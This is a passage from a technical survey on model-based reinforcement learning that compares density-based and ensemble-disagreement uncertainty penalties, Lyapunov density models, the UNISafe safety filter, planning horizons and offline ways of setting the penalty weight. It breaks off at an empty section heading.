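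MOPP scored higher than MBOP on ten of the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, though by 0.3 points or less on two of them. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, it reached 92.9, while its own behavior model scored 13.5. MOPP and MBOP also use different kinds of networks and value estimates, so MOPP's higher scores can't be attributed to pruning alone.

Newer methods build familiarity into how a planner generates candidate plans. *VPFlow* (2026) trains a generative policy that turns random noise into actions like those in the data. The planner then searches over the noise instead of the actions, so its plans stay close to the data. *LeFlow* (2026) learns to generate whole paths through latent space, converts them into actions, and runs those actions through the world model to check where they lead. *IPD* (2026) filters planned trajectories by disagreement, much as MOPP does, but then trains a policy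 on the trajectories that remain.

### Following the gradient of the data density

A planner that improves its plan by gradient steps needs to know which way leads back to the data. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, argue that density is better suited to this than disagreement. They start from a smoothed distance between a point x, which here is a state and action together, and the recorded points xᵢ:

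d(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + constant

When σ is close to 0, this is half the squared distance to the nearest recorded point. It is also, up to a constant, −σ² times the log density of the data after blurring each recorded point with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Penalizing distance from the data is therefore the same as penalizing low density.

The negative gradient of d(x)² points from x toward a weighted average of the recorded points that favors nearer ones. Suppose the only recorded points are at 0 and 10, and the plan is at 3. With σ = 10, the weighted average is about 4.5, so the plan moves toward the empty middle. With σ = 1, the point at 10 has almost no weight, and the plan moves toward 0. Suh and colleagues start with a large σ, which gives a smooth pull that reaches far, and reduce σ during the search. They proved that a search that minimizes only this distance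 almost surely ends at a recorded point as σ shrinks to 0. If the planner also maximizes predicted return, it will settle between the data and the point where that return is highest.

Reducing an ensemble's disagreement does not necessarily lead back to the data. In an ensemble of two models whose predictions are curves, disagreement is zero wherever the curves cross, which may be far from any data. Adding models makes these dips in disagreement shallower but doesn't remove them. Gradient steps that reduce disagreement can stop in one of them.

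Suh and colleagues also argue that they can say how far distance underestimates the model's error. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

error at x ≤ error at the nearest recorded point + L × distance to that point

If the error at the nearest point is 0.01, L = 0.5 and the distance is 0.2, the error is at most 0.11. There is no comparable bound for an ensemble, because it would require knowing how randomly initialized networks behave away from their training data. But L is also unknown, and although a designer can estimate it from how the error varies between recorded points, the estimate may not hold outside the data. In the table example, errors measured in the middle would not show what happens at the edge.

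Computing the exact distance to the data would mean going through the whole dataset at every step. Score-guided planning instead trains a network to output the gradient directly. Training adds noise to recorded state-action pairs, and the network learns to point from the noisy pairs back toward the originals. The planner rolls out its actions in the world model, adds the gradient of the predicted reward to a weighted gradient from this network, and uses the sum to adjust the whole action sequence.

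They learned the gradient directly, instead of learning the density and differentiating it, because a nearly correct function can have a badly wrong slope. For example, a learned density could be within 0.001 of the true one everywhere, but if the error oscillates fast enough, the slopes could differ by 10.

### The test of score-guided planning

In the most demanding test, each action was a 32 × 32 image that specified where a dot should move, and each plan had 15 steps, so the planner had to choose 15,360 numbers. Suh and colleagues compared their method with three others: gradient-based planning without a penalty, gradient-based planning with an ensemble penalty, and CEM with an ensemble penalty.

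| Planner and penalty | Planned cost | Cost when executed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, score-guided penalty | 88 | 125 |
| Gradients, no penalty | 0.8 | 1,862 |
| Gradients, ensemble penalty | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| CEM, ensemble penalty | 2,245 | 2,902 |

Without a penalty, the planner exploited the model's errors, and the real cost was more than 2,000 times what the model had predicted. With the ensemble penalty, the plans already scored very badly in the model, so the search had failed before the model's errors could do harm. This supports the claim that disagreement is hard to reduce by gradient steps, but it doesn't show that disagreement is a poor measure of familiarity.

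The comparison also has weaknesses. All the penalties had a weight of 0.5, but disagreement and density are in different units, so the same weight may produce very different amounts of caution. CEM probably failed because it had to search over 15,360 numbers, and random samples rarely land on a good combination of that many.

On a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart with 60-step plans, CEM and gradient steps were both run using the ensemble penalty, and CEM got better final results. This fits the explanation that the gradient search got stuck in dips, because random samples can jump out of them. Score-guided planning beat both, but CEM drew only ten sequences per round, compared with 300 in the version that Tian and colleagues examined. Suh and colleagues also tried CEM with a learned distance to the data, but could not train the distance network well in a reasonable time. Without results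 for that combination, the test cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the search.

The D4RL scores give a rougher comparison between planners. MBOP keeps actions close to past behavior, MOPP loosens that constraint and discards trajectories on which its models disagree, and score-guided planning penalizes trajectories that enter regions with little data.

| Data | MBOP | MOPP | Score-guided planning |
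|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.3 | 9.4 | 31.3 |
| Hopper, random | 10.8 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 8.1 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.6 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 48.8 | 31.8 | 60.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 41.0 | 80.7 | 36.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 105.9 | 106.2 | 61.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 55.1 | 95.4 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 70.2 | 92.9 | 103.0 |
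| Average | 43.4 | 53.5 | 52.9 |

MOPP and score-guided planning have almost the same average score, but their results on individual datasets differ by as much as 45 points. The planners also differ in their networks, horizons and tuning, so these scores can't establish which signal is better.

Suh and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot that pushed a box, using 750 recorded steps from about 100 demonstrations. The state was the positions of markers fixed to the box, so the distances between the markers should stay constant. Without the penalty, the model predicted positions that violated this constraint within a few steps. With the penalty, the predicted distances held, and the robot could push the box to three different goal areas.

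They acknowledge that the method discourages useful extrapolation, as on the left side of the table in the earlier example. They also acknowledge that they did not study random outcomes like the scattering blocks. Planning could also take one to two seconds per iteration, which is too slow for many robots.

### When density models rate the unfamiliar as likely

The four cases assume that the planner has the true density, but in practice it has to use a learned one, which can be badly wrong. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The paper measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Since each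 image has 3,072 dimensions, the model assigned a typical house number a higher likelihood than a typical CIFAR-10 image by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

The same error occurred in two other kinds of generative model, and in models trained on clothing, faces and a large general set of photographs. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier wouldn't have prevented it. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that these models generally assign higher likelihood to simpler images, and that correcting the likelihood for an image's complexity made it a good detector of unfamiliar inputs.

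Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered another explanation, which applies even to a perfect density model. In a normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the center, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it. A point at the center would get the highest likelihood despite being unlike the samples. They proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value for the training data, so that unusually high values are also treated as suspicious. This check detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where likelihood alone had failed.

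A planner could make the problem worse because it searches for highly rated states. If the density model rates plain images highly, the penalty would steer a robot toward blank walls and empty floors, whether or not the data contain them. At the right-hand edge of the table, such a model might rate the bare floor below as familiar while every ensemble member made the same wrong prediction, so neither signal would stop the robot.

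It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. These experiments used raw images, whereas many planners work with a few joint angles or the features of a pretrained encoder. They also tested likelihoods, not reconstruction errors like those Jing and Boularias used. However, an autoencoder might also reconstruct a simple but unfamiliar state well. Score-guided planning avoids some of the risk by learning only the direction back to the data.

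### When ensembles agree in error

The members of an ensemble often agree on a wrong prediction because they share parts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* examined the five-member world model that Li and colleagues released for their walking robots, and found that each member shares 89% of its parameters with all the others. If the shared part fails to capture something about the robot's state, none of the five can take it into account, so it won't cause their predictions to differ.

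The study divided the squared error of the one-step predictions by the squared error that the members' spread implied, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the spread fully accounted for the error. The ratio was 174 for the released model. For ensembles trained for the study and tested on new recordings, it was 7.6 with a shared network and 2.6 with five separate ones. Separate members therefore help, but they also have more parameters in total, and the 7.6 and 2.6 come from only four stretches of recording.

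Even fully separate networks can share a wrong assumption. If a hundred networks have all learned from the recordings that the box moves as far as the arm pushes it, they would all predict that it slides past the edge of the table. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* calls this "model inadequacy". At most, disagreement estimates the uncertainty about which parameters are right for a given kind of model. It doesn't show whether that kind of model is right.

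The shortfall also grows along a plan. The released model's spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at the first step, and 31 times larger over 100 steps, to cover the usual share of errors. A single penalty weight cannot correct for both, so the penalty will be too small for long plans or too large for short ones. The shortfall grows partly because the released code restarts all the ensemble members from their average prediction at every step. With these restarts, only 4.6% of the errors over 100 steps were within one standard deviation of the spread, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. When each member followed its own predictions instead, 33% were.

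Disagreement still ranked the predictions well. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the released model's error was 0.90. But all the recordings showed one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, so the test included nothing like the edge of the table. Lu and colleagues' results on simulated robots suggest that the ranking would be less reliable there, because their best measure was better at finding large errors than at finding states far from the data.

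### What a fair comparison would need

The experiments by Suh and colleagues come closest to directly comparing density and disagreement inside a planner, and they favor density only for gradient-based search. There seems to be no similar test from 2025 or 2026. *Learning from World Feedback* uses a suitable design, keeping one sampling-based planner fixed while changing the risk term in its objective. A fair test would try each signal in such a planner, with the same world model and equal effort tuning each weight. It would also need to include all four hard cases, since on most benchmark tasks the models disagree in the same states where the data are thin.

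## Staying in familiar states beyond the planning horizon

Designers often expect one penalty to keep the agent out of unfamiliar states within the planning horizon, keep it able to avoid them after the horizon ends, and return it to familiar states once it has left them. A penalty on each simulated step is designed for the first of these. Even with a perfect model and a perfect uncertainty estimate, it can leave the agent unable to avoid unfamiliar states after the horizon ends.

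### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car's training data cover a road only as far as a bridge. The car is 140 meters from the bridge and travels 30 meters per step. Each step of braking lowers its speed by 5 meters per step, so it needs 75 meters to stop (25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5). The planner looks two steps ahead, tries to cover as much distance as possible, and heavily penalizes any plan that goes beyond the bridge.

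| Step | Distance to the bridge | Can the car still stop in time? | Distance left after two steps at full speed | Penalty for keeping full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 m | Yes | 80 m | None |
| 2 | 110 m | Yes | 50 m | None |
| 3 | 80 m | Yes | 20 m | None |
| 4 | 50 m | No | Past the bridge | Large |

The car could start braking at any of the first three steps and stop in time, but the planner doesn't brake because its plans at those steps have no penalty without braking. At step 4 it brakes, and that plan also has no penalty because two steps of braking cover only 45 meters, but at step 5 every plan crosses the bridge.

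A longer horizon would help, but a larger penalty weight would not, because the uncertainty it multiplies is zero while the car can still stop. A horizon of four steps is enough from this starting point. Six steps are enough from any distance at which the car can still stop, because they cover one more step at full speed followed by a complete stop. But the designer of a robot arm rarely knows how many steps a recovery takes.

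### Lyapunov density models

In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) showed that no fixed horizon is long enough for every dataset, even if the planner has the true dynamics and the true data density. In their example, an agent starts at 0 on a number line, earns a reward of 1 for each step to the right, and plans ten steps ahead. In the data, a player walks either left to −10 and stays there, or right to 10 and tries one of 100 actions at random. Each ordinary move makes up 1/22 of the data, while each action at 10 makes up 1/2,200.

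A planner that accepts only common moves will go right, since all ten moves it simulates are common. But the data contain no moves back from the states between 0 and 10, so the agent has to continue to 10, where every action is rare. If it had gone left, it could have stayed at −10 indefinitely. A planner with a longer horizon has the same problem on a longer number line.

Their remedy is a *Lyapunov density model*, which values a state and action by the lowest data density the agent must accept from then on, assuming it chooses its later actions as well as possible:

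G(s,a) = min over later actions of [ max over present and later steps of −log p ]

Suppose that 80 meters from the bridge, keeping full speed has a density of 0.10 in the data, braking has a density of 0.02, and anything past the bridge has a density of 0.0001. A one-step density penalty favors full speed. The Lyapunov density model assigns full speed a value of 0.0001, because the car can then no longer stop in time. It assigns braking a value of 0.02 if the rest of the stop has a density of at least 0.02 throughout.

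G can be calculated one step at a time:

G(s,a) = max { −log p(s,a), min over next actions a′ of G(next state, a′) }

A neural network can therefore learn G from recorded transitions, much as other networks learn to estimate future return. The planner rejects, rather than penalizes, any plan with a step where G exceeds −log c. Here c is the lowest density the designer accepts. If G is exact and the dynamics are deterministic, an agent that starts within the limit can keep the density at or above c forever, however short its planning horizon.

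The starting condition matters because an agent can start in a state that is common in the data and still have no way to stay in common states. Kang and colleagues studied a simple system that spirals outward unless a controller holds it back. The agent could stay in only a small part of the densest region when the data came from random actions, but in most of that region when the data came from a controller that stabilized the system.

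A learned G gives a weaker guarantee. Kang and colleagues use a discount factor that makes low densities in the distant future count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and c = 0.01, their bound guarantees a density of only about 0.000003 after 100 steps, before accounting for network errors. They show that some systems, such as stable ones, don't need the discount.

Kang and colleagues tested the method with model predictive control (MPC) on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated diabetes patient whose glucose the controller had to regulate. With each method at its best threshold, theirs earned more reward on all three tasks than limits based on one-step density or ensemble disagreement. On the hopper, a loose limit let the robot fall, a moderate one let it reach its goal, and a strict one made it stand still. The evidence that the method kept the robot in familiar states is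 indirect, because they counted failures such as falls instead of measuring density along the robot's path.

### UNISafe

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, apply a similar calculation to robots that rely on cameras. Their system, UNISafe, checks the actions of any existing policy or human operator and overrides those that could lead to failure. Its designers prepare it from offline data in four stages:

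1. They train a latent world model, along with a classifier that recognizes visible failures such as a toppled block.
2. They train a separate ensemble to predict the next latent state. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the members' pooled predictions minus the average entropy of each member's own prediction. The score is zero if all the members predict the same spread of outcomes, however wide.
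3. They set a threshold on this score by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to control the rate of false alarms.
4. They train a safety value and a fallback policy inside the world model, treating any prediction above the threshold as a failure.

Suppose the designer sets the threshold using 99 held-out trajectories and chooses 5% for both error rates. For each trajectory, the designer finds the score that 5% of its steps exceed, then uses the 95th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed the threshold. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses.

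The safety value comes from *reachability analysis*, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. At each step, the safety margin is the smaller of two numbers, the classifier's margin from a visible failure and a multiple of (threshold − uncertainty). Leaving out a discount, the value is

V(z) = min { margin at z, max over actions of V(next latent state) }

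A negative V means that the robot will fail or enter an unreliable region whatever it does. At runtime, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state exceeds a small positive threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action with the highest V. In the car example, an accurate filter would override the driver at step 3.

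Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car whose 1,000 recorded trajectories never left a safe strip. The filter correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%. A density model that used only latent states identified just 56% of the unsafe states, because the world model predicted that a car leaving the region covered by the data would jump back to an ordinary position. Including the action in the density model raised this to 87%.

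In a harder simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The data were 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories from the task policy. The table gives results from 1,000 random starts. Model error is the world model's average loss on the trajectories the robot actually followed.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions overridden | Model error |
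|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% | 59.3 |
| Visible failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% | 60.2 |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% | 43.1 |
| UNISafe, variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% | 39.1 |
| UNISafe, largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% | 41.4 |
| UNISafe, density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% | 41.4 |

Adding uncertainty to the filter for visible failures cut failures from 30% to 20%, but success rose by only four percentage points because more attempts ran out of time. The drop in model error is the best evidence here that the filter kept the robot in familiar states, since the error did not drop with the filter that ignored uncertainty. Using ordinary disagreement (the variance of the ensemble members' means) instead of UNISafe's own score led to slightly fewer failures but more than three times as many timeouts.

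In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The data were 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. When a person steered the arm, UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling but corrected erratic movements. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that guards only against visible failures. The replayed commands did not change when the filter made corrections, so this test measures protection against bad commands, not whether the robot can still finish the task.

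UNISafe learns both V and the fallback policy inside the world model whose errors it is meant to guard against. If the ensemble assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction, V will be wrong too. Seo and colleagues do not guarantee the safety of the whole system, and they assume the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance pushes it out. UNISafe also averages over random outcomes instead of preparing for bad ones. In the later *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, Seo (2026) trains policies against difficult but realistic imagined futures.

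### Returning to familiar states

Once an agent is in an unfamiliar state, every plan may be uncertain. If they are all equally uncertain, the penalty doesn't affect the choice, and the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return where those predictions are least reliable. A hard limit on uncertainty rejects every plan, so the planner needs a fallback.

If the plans differ in uncertainty, the penalty favors the one with the lowest total, which may not lead back to familiar states. Suppose a robot arm adds 1 unit of uncertainty per step if it holds still, while returning to familiar states adds 3, 2 and 1 units over three steps and nothing after that. With a three-step horizon, holding still totals 3 units and returning totals 6, so the penalty favors holding still. Returning has the lower total only if the horizon is longer than six steps.

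Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, made returning to demonstrated states the planner's explicit goal. Their method, POIR, learns from human demonstrations of a task and uses no task reward. Like MBOP, it builds plans by adding noise to the actions of a policy cloned from the demonstrations. The planner simulates 4,000 five-step trajectories and executes the first action of the one with the highest *imitation reward*. In one version, this reward is minus the distance from each predicted state to the nearest demonstrated state. Other versions use disagreement among the cloned policies or among the world models.

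The distance reward can work with a short horizon because every step toward the data improves the score, even if the plan doesn't get all the way back. But the reward doesn't measure whether the model predicts the route correctly.

Cideron and colleagues tested POIR on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with 200 demonstrations for each, and started the arm farther from its usual position than in the demonstrations. When the task was to put a can in a bin, POIR did about as well as the cloned policies alone from ordinary starts, but its success rate was 20% to 30% higher from moderately unusual ones. After a failed grasp, the cloned policy carried on as if it were holding the object, whereas POIR tried again. The planner never succeeded at any task without the cloned policy's proposals, so the objective of returning to familiar states was not enough without good candidate actions.

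POIR did better still after 500,000 steps of practice, during which it retrained its world model on its own experience. From the most unusual starts, the distance version succeeded about 50 percentage points more often than the cloned policies on two of the tasks. Practice makes more states familiar to the model by adding training data from outside the demonstrations, but the planner still tries to return to the demonstrator's states. The version that uses disagreement among world models keeps a frozen copy of the original ensemble, because otherwise the reward for returning would fade as the agent gathered data elsewhere. Cideron and colleagues did not test POIR on a real robot.

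### How far ahead to look

A longer horizon would have saved the car and sent the robot arm back, but it also makes the planner rely on predictions with more accumulated error. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) notes that a model's average error does not show whether a particular rollout can be trusted, or for how long. Wang's *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) estimates how long a rollout stays trustworthy when the model has known symmetries. It combines the one-step error with an estimate of how fast errors grow, then calibrates the result.

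The rate at which errors grow can matter more than the one-step error. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01, existing errors grow by 20% per step, and the planner can tolerate a total error of 0.1. It can then look six steps ahead. Halving the one-step error extends this to only eight steps.

The best horizon also depends on how the model was trained. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained models of a four-legged robot on rollouts of different lengths. Training on 8-step rollouts gave a lower error over 32 steps than training on 32-step rollouts (0.274 versus 0.314), but a higher error over 160 steps (0.458 versus 0.429). Ending each training rollout when ensemble disagreement passed a threshold gave errors of 0.288 over 32 steps and 0.389 over 160, and used 72% fewer simulated steps than training on 32-step rollouts.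 They shortened rollouts only while training the model, not while planning.

AHEAD, a robot-arm system from *Intercepting the Future* (2026), adjusts how far ahead it predicts while the robot is running. It draws several predictions at each step and stops the rollout when their spread exceeds the 90th percentile from the training data, or after ten steps. Predictions of steady motion therefore run longer than predictions of what follows a collision.

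Stopping a rollout early protects a planner from bad predictions, but it keeps the agent in familiar states only if the planner treats the stop as a bad outcome, as in MOReL and UNISafe. Otherwise, a plan that took the car across the bridge would not be penalized for what happened after the crossing.

Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, keep a fixed horizon of 15 steps but vary how much the later ones count. An ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate later return, supplies an alternative to the rest of the rollout. The score of a plan from step t onward is

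Gₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − kₜ) × (critics' mean estimate at step t+1) + kₜ × Gₜ₊₁ ]

where rₜ is the predicted reward and kₜ is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.95 at every step, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 60% of its weight, apart from the discount γ. If k is 0.5, it keeps about 0.1%.

ELVIS lowers k when the critics' mean estimate plus a multiple of their disagreement is high. Either greater disagreement or a higher predicted value can therefore make the planner rely less on imagined steps. ELVIS subtracts no penalty for uncertainty. Du and colleagues describe the rule as optimistic and use it partly to encourage exploration, so it does not steer the agent toward familiar states. When k falls because the critics disagree, the planner also relies more on the average of those same critics.

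ELVIS ranked first or second on all 14 simulated control tasks with camera images. A 15-step horizon did much better than a 5-step one, and performance dropped sharply without the uncertainty-based rule for k. This supports the idea that long plans need a way to discount unreliable steps. In five trials per method with a real sand-spraying robot, ELVIS left a surface roughness of 2.2 mm, compared with 9.3 mm for DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm for TD-MPC2. DreamerV3 doesn't plan while acting and TD-MPC2 has no recurrent memory, so the hardware results don't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

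In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) instead train the world model to predict greater variance for steps further ahead. They report better control than earlier methods on three sets of simulated tasks. But if the variance grew at the same rate in every state, penalizing it would not change how a planner ranks plans of the same length. The penalty can keep the planner in familiar states only if the variance grows faster on plans that leave the training data than on plans that stay within it.

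## Setting the penalty weight without online trials

The penalty weight λ is the amount of extra predicted return the planner requires to accept one more unit of uncertainty. Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route, with a predicted return of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5, or an untried shortcut, with a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 2. The shortcut has 3 more units of predicted return and 1.5 more units of uncertainty, so the planner chooses it if λ is below 2 and the usual route if λ is above 2.

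### The same weight in different units

That break-even value of 2 depends on the units of both quantities. The next table keeps λ at 3 and changes only the units.

| Change | Shortcut | Usual route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 | Usual route |
| All rewards multiplied by 10 | 100 − 6 = 94 | 70 − 1.5 = 68.5 | Shortcut |
| All latent numbers divided by 10 | 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 | 7 − 0.15 = 6.85 | Shortcut |
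| Rewards multiplied by 10, uncertainty measured in return | 100 − 60 = 40 | 70 − 15 = 55 | Usual route |

In the second and third rows, the robot takes more risks, although neither the world nor the model's accuracy has changed. The scale of the latent numbers can change by accident, because a retrained encoder may predict just as well at a different scale. If uncertainty is measured by variance, dividing the latent numbers by 10 would divide the penalty by 100.

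The method in the last row avoids the problem by measuring disagreement in predicted returns, as Evers and colleagues do, so λ does not need retuning when the rewards are rescaled.

### Why recorded data can't settle the question

Even with sensible units, someone has to set λ. If it is too low, the planner will choose overrated plans, and if it is too high, the planner will reject good ones. Either error shows only when the agent executes the overrated or rejected plans, which takes it into the unfamiliar states that the penalty is meant to avoid.

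Suppose the robot's recordings cover only the usual route. The shortcut might really be worth 10, in which case the best λ is below 2, or it might end at a flight of stairs and be worth 0, in which case the best λ is above 2. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so no method can find the right λ from them without assuming something about how the model's errors outside the data relate to its errors inside it.

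Most researchers set the penalty weight by running trials, as Li and colleagues did when they compared three weights on their walking robots. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, complain that methods for learning from recorded data usually depend on undocumented trials of this kind. Theory provides a weight without trials, but that weight is far too large to use.

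### Scaling the penalty to the estimated values

TD-MPC2 is a successor to the latent planner described at the start. It searches three steps ahead with MPPI and uses an ensemble of value networks to estimate the return after that. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, trained a single agent on recorded data from 80 simulated control tasks. Estimated values can differ drastically between tasks, so they considered it infeasible to set a separate weight for each one. In an appendix they tried a penalty that scales itself:

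u = c × (mean of the value estimates) × (standard deviation of the value estimates)

The planner subtracts u at each of the three planned steps and again at the final state. The agent needs no retraining, and all the tasks use the same coefficient c. The average normalized score was 56.5 without a penalty, 58.1 with c = 0.001, 62.0 with c = 0.01 and 44.1 with c = 0.1.

However, the planner's caution still depends on the reward scale under this formula. Suppose the value estimates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. With c = 0.01, the penalty at each state is 0.1, or 1% of the estimated value. If all rewards are 10 times larger, the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the penalty is 10, or 10% of the value. The planner is more cautious on tasks with larger rewards because the standard deviation already grows in proportion to the rewards, and the formula multiplies it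 by the mean. On a task with negative values, the formula would give a bonus for disagreement.

The value networks also share one dynamics model, so their disagreement reveals an error in the predicted path only if the path leads to a state where their value estimates differ. The method comes with no guarantee, and Hansen and colleagues present the results only as a direction for future research. They expect c = 0.01 to work on other datasets but did not test this.

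### Calibrating the weight on held-out errors

A designer could set the penalty weight by *split conformal prediction*, much as Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold in their safety filter. For example, the designer could hold 99 recorded episodes out of the training data and take one ten-step stretch from each.

1. The ensemble predicts the return of each stretch from its recorded starting state and actions.
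2. The designer subtracts the actual return from the mean prediction and divides the result by the ensemble's standard deviation. A score of 1.5 means that the ensemble overestimated the return by 1.5 of its own standard deviations.
3. The designer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.8.
4. The planner uses λ = 1.8, so it ranks plans by the mean prediction minus 1.8 standard deviations.

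For a new stretch from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, this penalized score has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the actual return. Because the source is the same, the new stretch's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof doesn't require an accurate model. A worse model or a more overconfident ensemble leads to a larger λ.

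This guarantee applies to a single stretch that the planner did not help choose. Suppose the planner compares several candidates with equal true returns, equal ensemble spreads, and independent errors. The candidate with the highest penalized score is then the one whose return is most overestimated, so the limit holds for it only if it holds for every candidate. The chance of that is about 35% with 10 candidates and practically zero with 1,000.

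The designer could restore the 90% guarantee for 1,000 candidates by allowing each a failure rate of 0.01%, but this would require at least 9,999 held-out episodes. It would still assume that the candidates resemble the recordings, so the conformal weight is well founded only for familiar plans.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses conformal prediction in a form of worst-case planning. Its planner controls a system from camera images and uses calibrated limits on the latent prediction error to set the safety margin each plan must keep. It reached goals more often and more safely than earlier latent planners. Its calibration, too, depends on how closely the states met during control resemble the calibration data.

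### Ranking weights with an offline evaluator

*Offline policy evaluation* estimates one policy's return from data collected with another policy. To choose λ, a designer could estimate the agent's return under each candidate weight and keep the weight with the highest estimate. The designer can't simply use the planner's own model for these estimates, because λ = 0 gives the highest predicted return in that model by definition.

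A separate evaluator has errors of its own. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) also argue in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if an evaluator estimated policies' performance better than the mechanism used to train them, designers should train with the evaluator instead. Designers would then again have no independent way to evaluate the policies.

Fellows and colleagues nevertheless propose two methods that use only recorded data. SOReL trains a policy and predicts its return, while TOReL chooses the settings of other methods, including the penalties in MOPO and MOReL. Both start by training an ensemble to approximate the range of plausible worlds, and check it with a quantity called the *posterior information loss*. For models that predict normal distributions, this loss is the sum of two terms:

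loss = E + V

E is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, and V is the variance of the members around that average. Both are divided by twice the variance of the predicted noise and averaged over states and actions. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Choose the settings of the models and the ensemble to make the loss small while keeping E and V roughly equal. If E is much larger than V, the ensemble is confidently wrong.
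2. Train a policy with each candidate value of the remaining settings, such as the penalty weight.
3. Run each policy in the ensemble's simulated worlds and keep the one with the highest median return.

The walking-robot model in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* would clearly fail the check in step 1, because its errors were far larger than its spread implied.

Fellows and colleagues proved a bound on SOReL's regret, which is how far its policy falls short of the best possible one:

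regret ≤ 2 × (largest possible regret) × √(1 − exp(−loss / (1 − γ)))

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible regret is 100. A loss of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 20. But once the loss exceeds about 0.003, the bound is above 100, so it guarantees nothing. For a single predicted number, with E and V equal, staying below 0.003 requires a typical error of at most about 5% of the noise's standard deviation.

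The theorem also uses the loss E along the path of whichever policy makes it largest, but a designer can measure E only on recorded data. If some policy leads to unfamiliar states where the ensemble is wrong, the measured loss may be small while the true loss is large. The measured loss is therefore useful for comparing settings, but the bound gives no guarantee for a policy that reaches states outside the data.

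In simulation, SOReL predicted returns much more accurately than fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a common evaluator that learns a value function for a fixed policy. On HalfCheetah, the average error was 120 for SOReL and 470 for FQE. On Hopper, it was 70 for SOReL and 550 for FQE. The HalfCheetah figures cover only the dataset sizes at which E and V were well matched. Fellows and colleagues also collected these datasets themselves and made sure they covered a wide range of states and actions, so the policies had fewer unfamiliar states to reach.

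TOReL's results are more directly relevant to choosing λ, because TOReL only has to rank the settings. Its predicted returns had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where Fellows and colleagues also tested other evaluators, TOReL reached that level of correlation on six and FQE on four. A tuning method that ran trials in the environment needed between 5,000 and 36,000 samples to match TOReL on four datasets, and did not match it on a fifth dataset within its budget.

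These are good results for a method that runs no trials, but a designer could not have relied on the ranking for ten of the tasks. The results also come from trained policies. Ranking weights for a planner would require running the full search at every step of every simulated episode. The simulated worlds would also have to differ from the models the planner searches, or the planner could exploit the evaluator's errors.

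### Replacing the weight with an uncertainty budget

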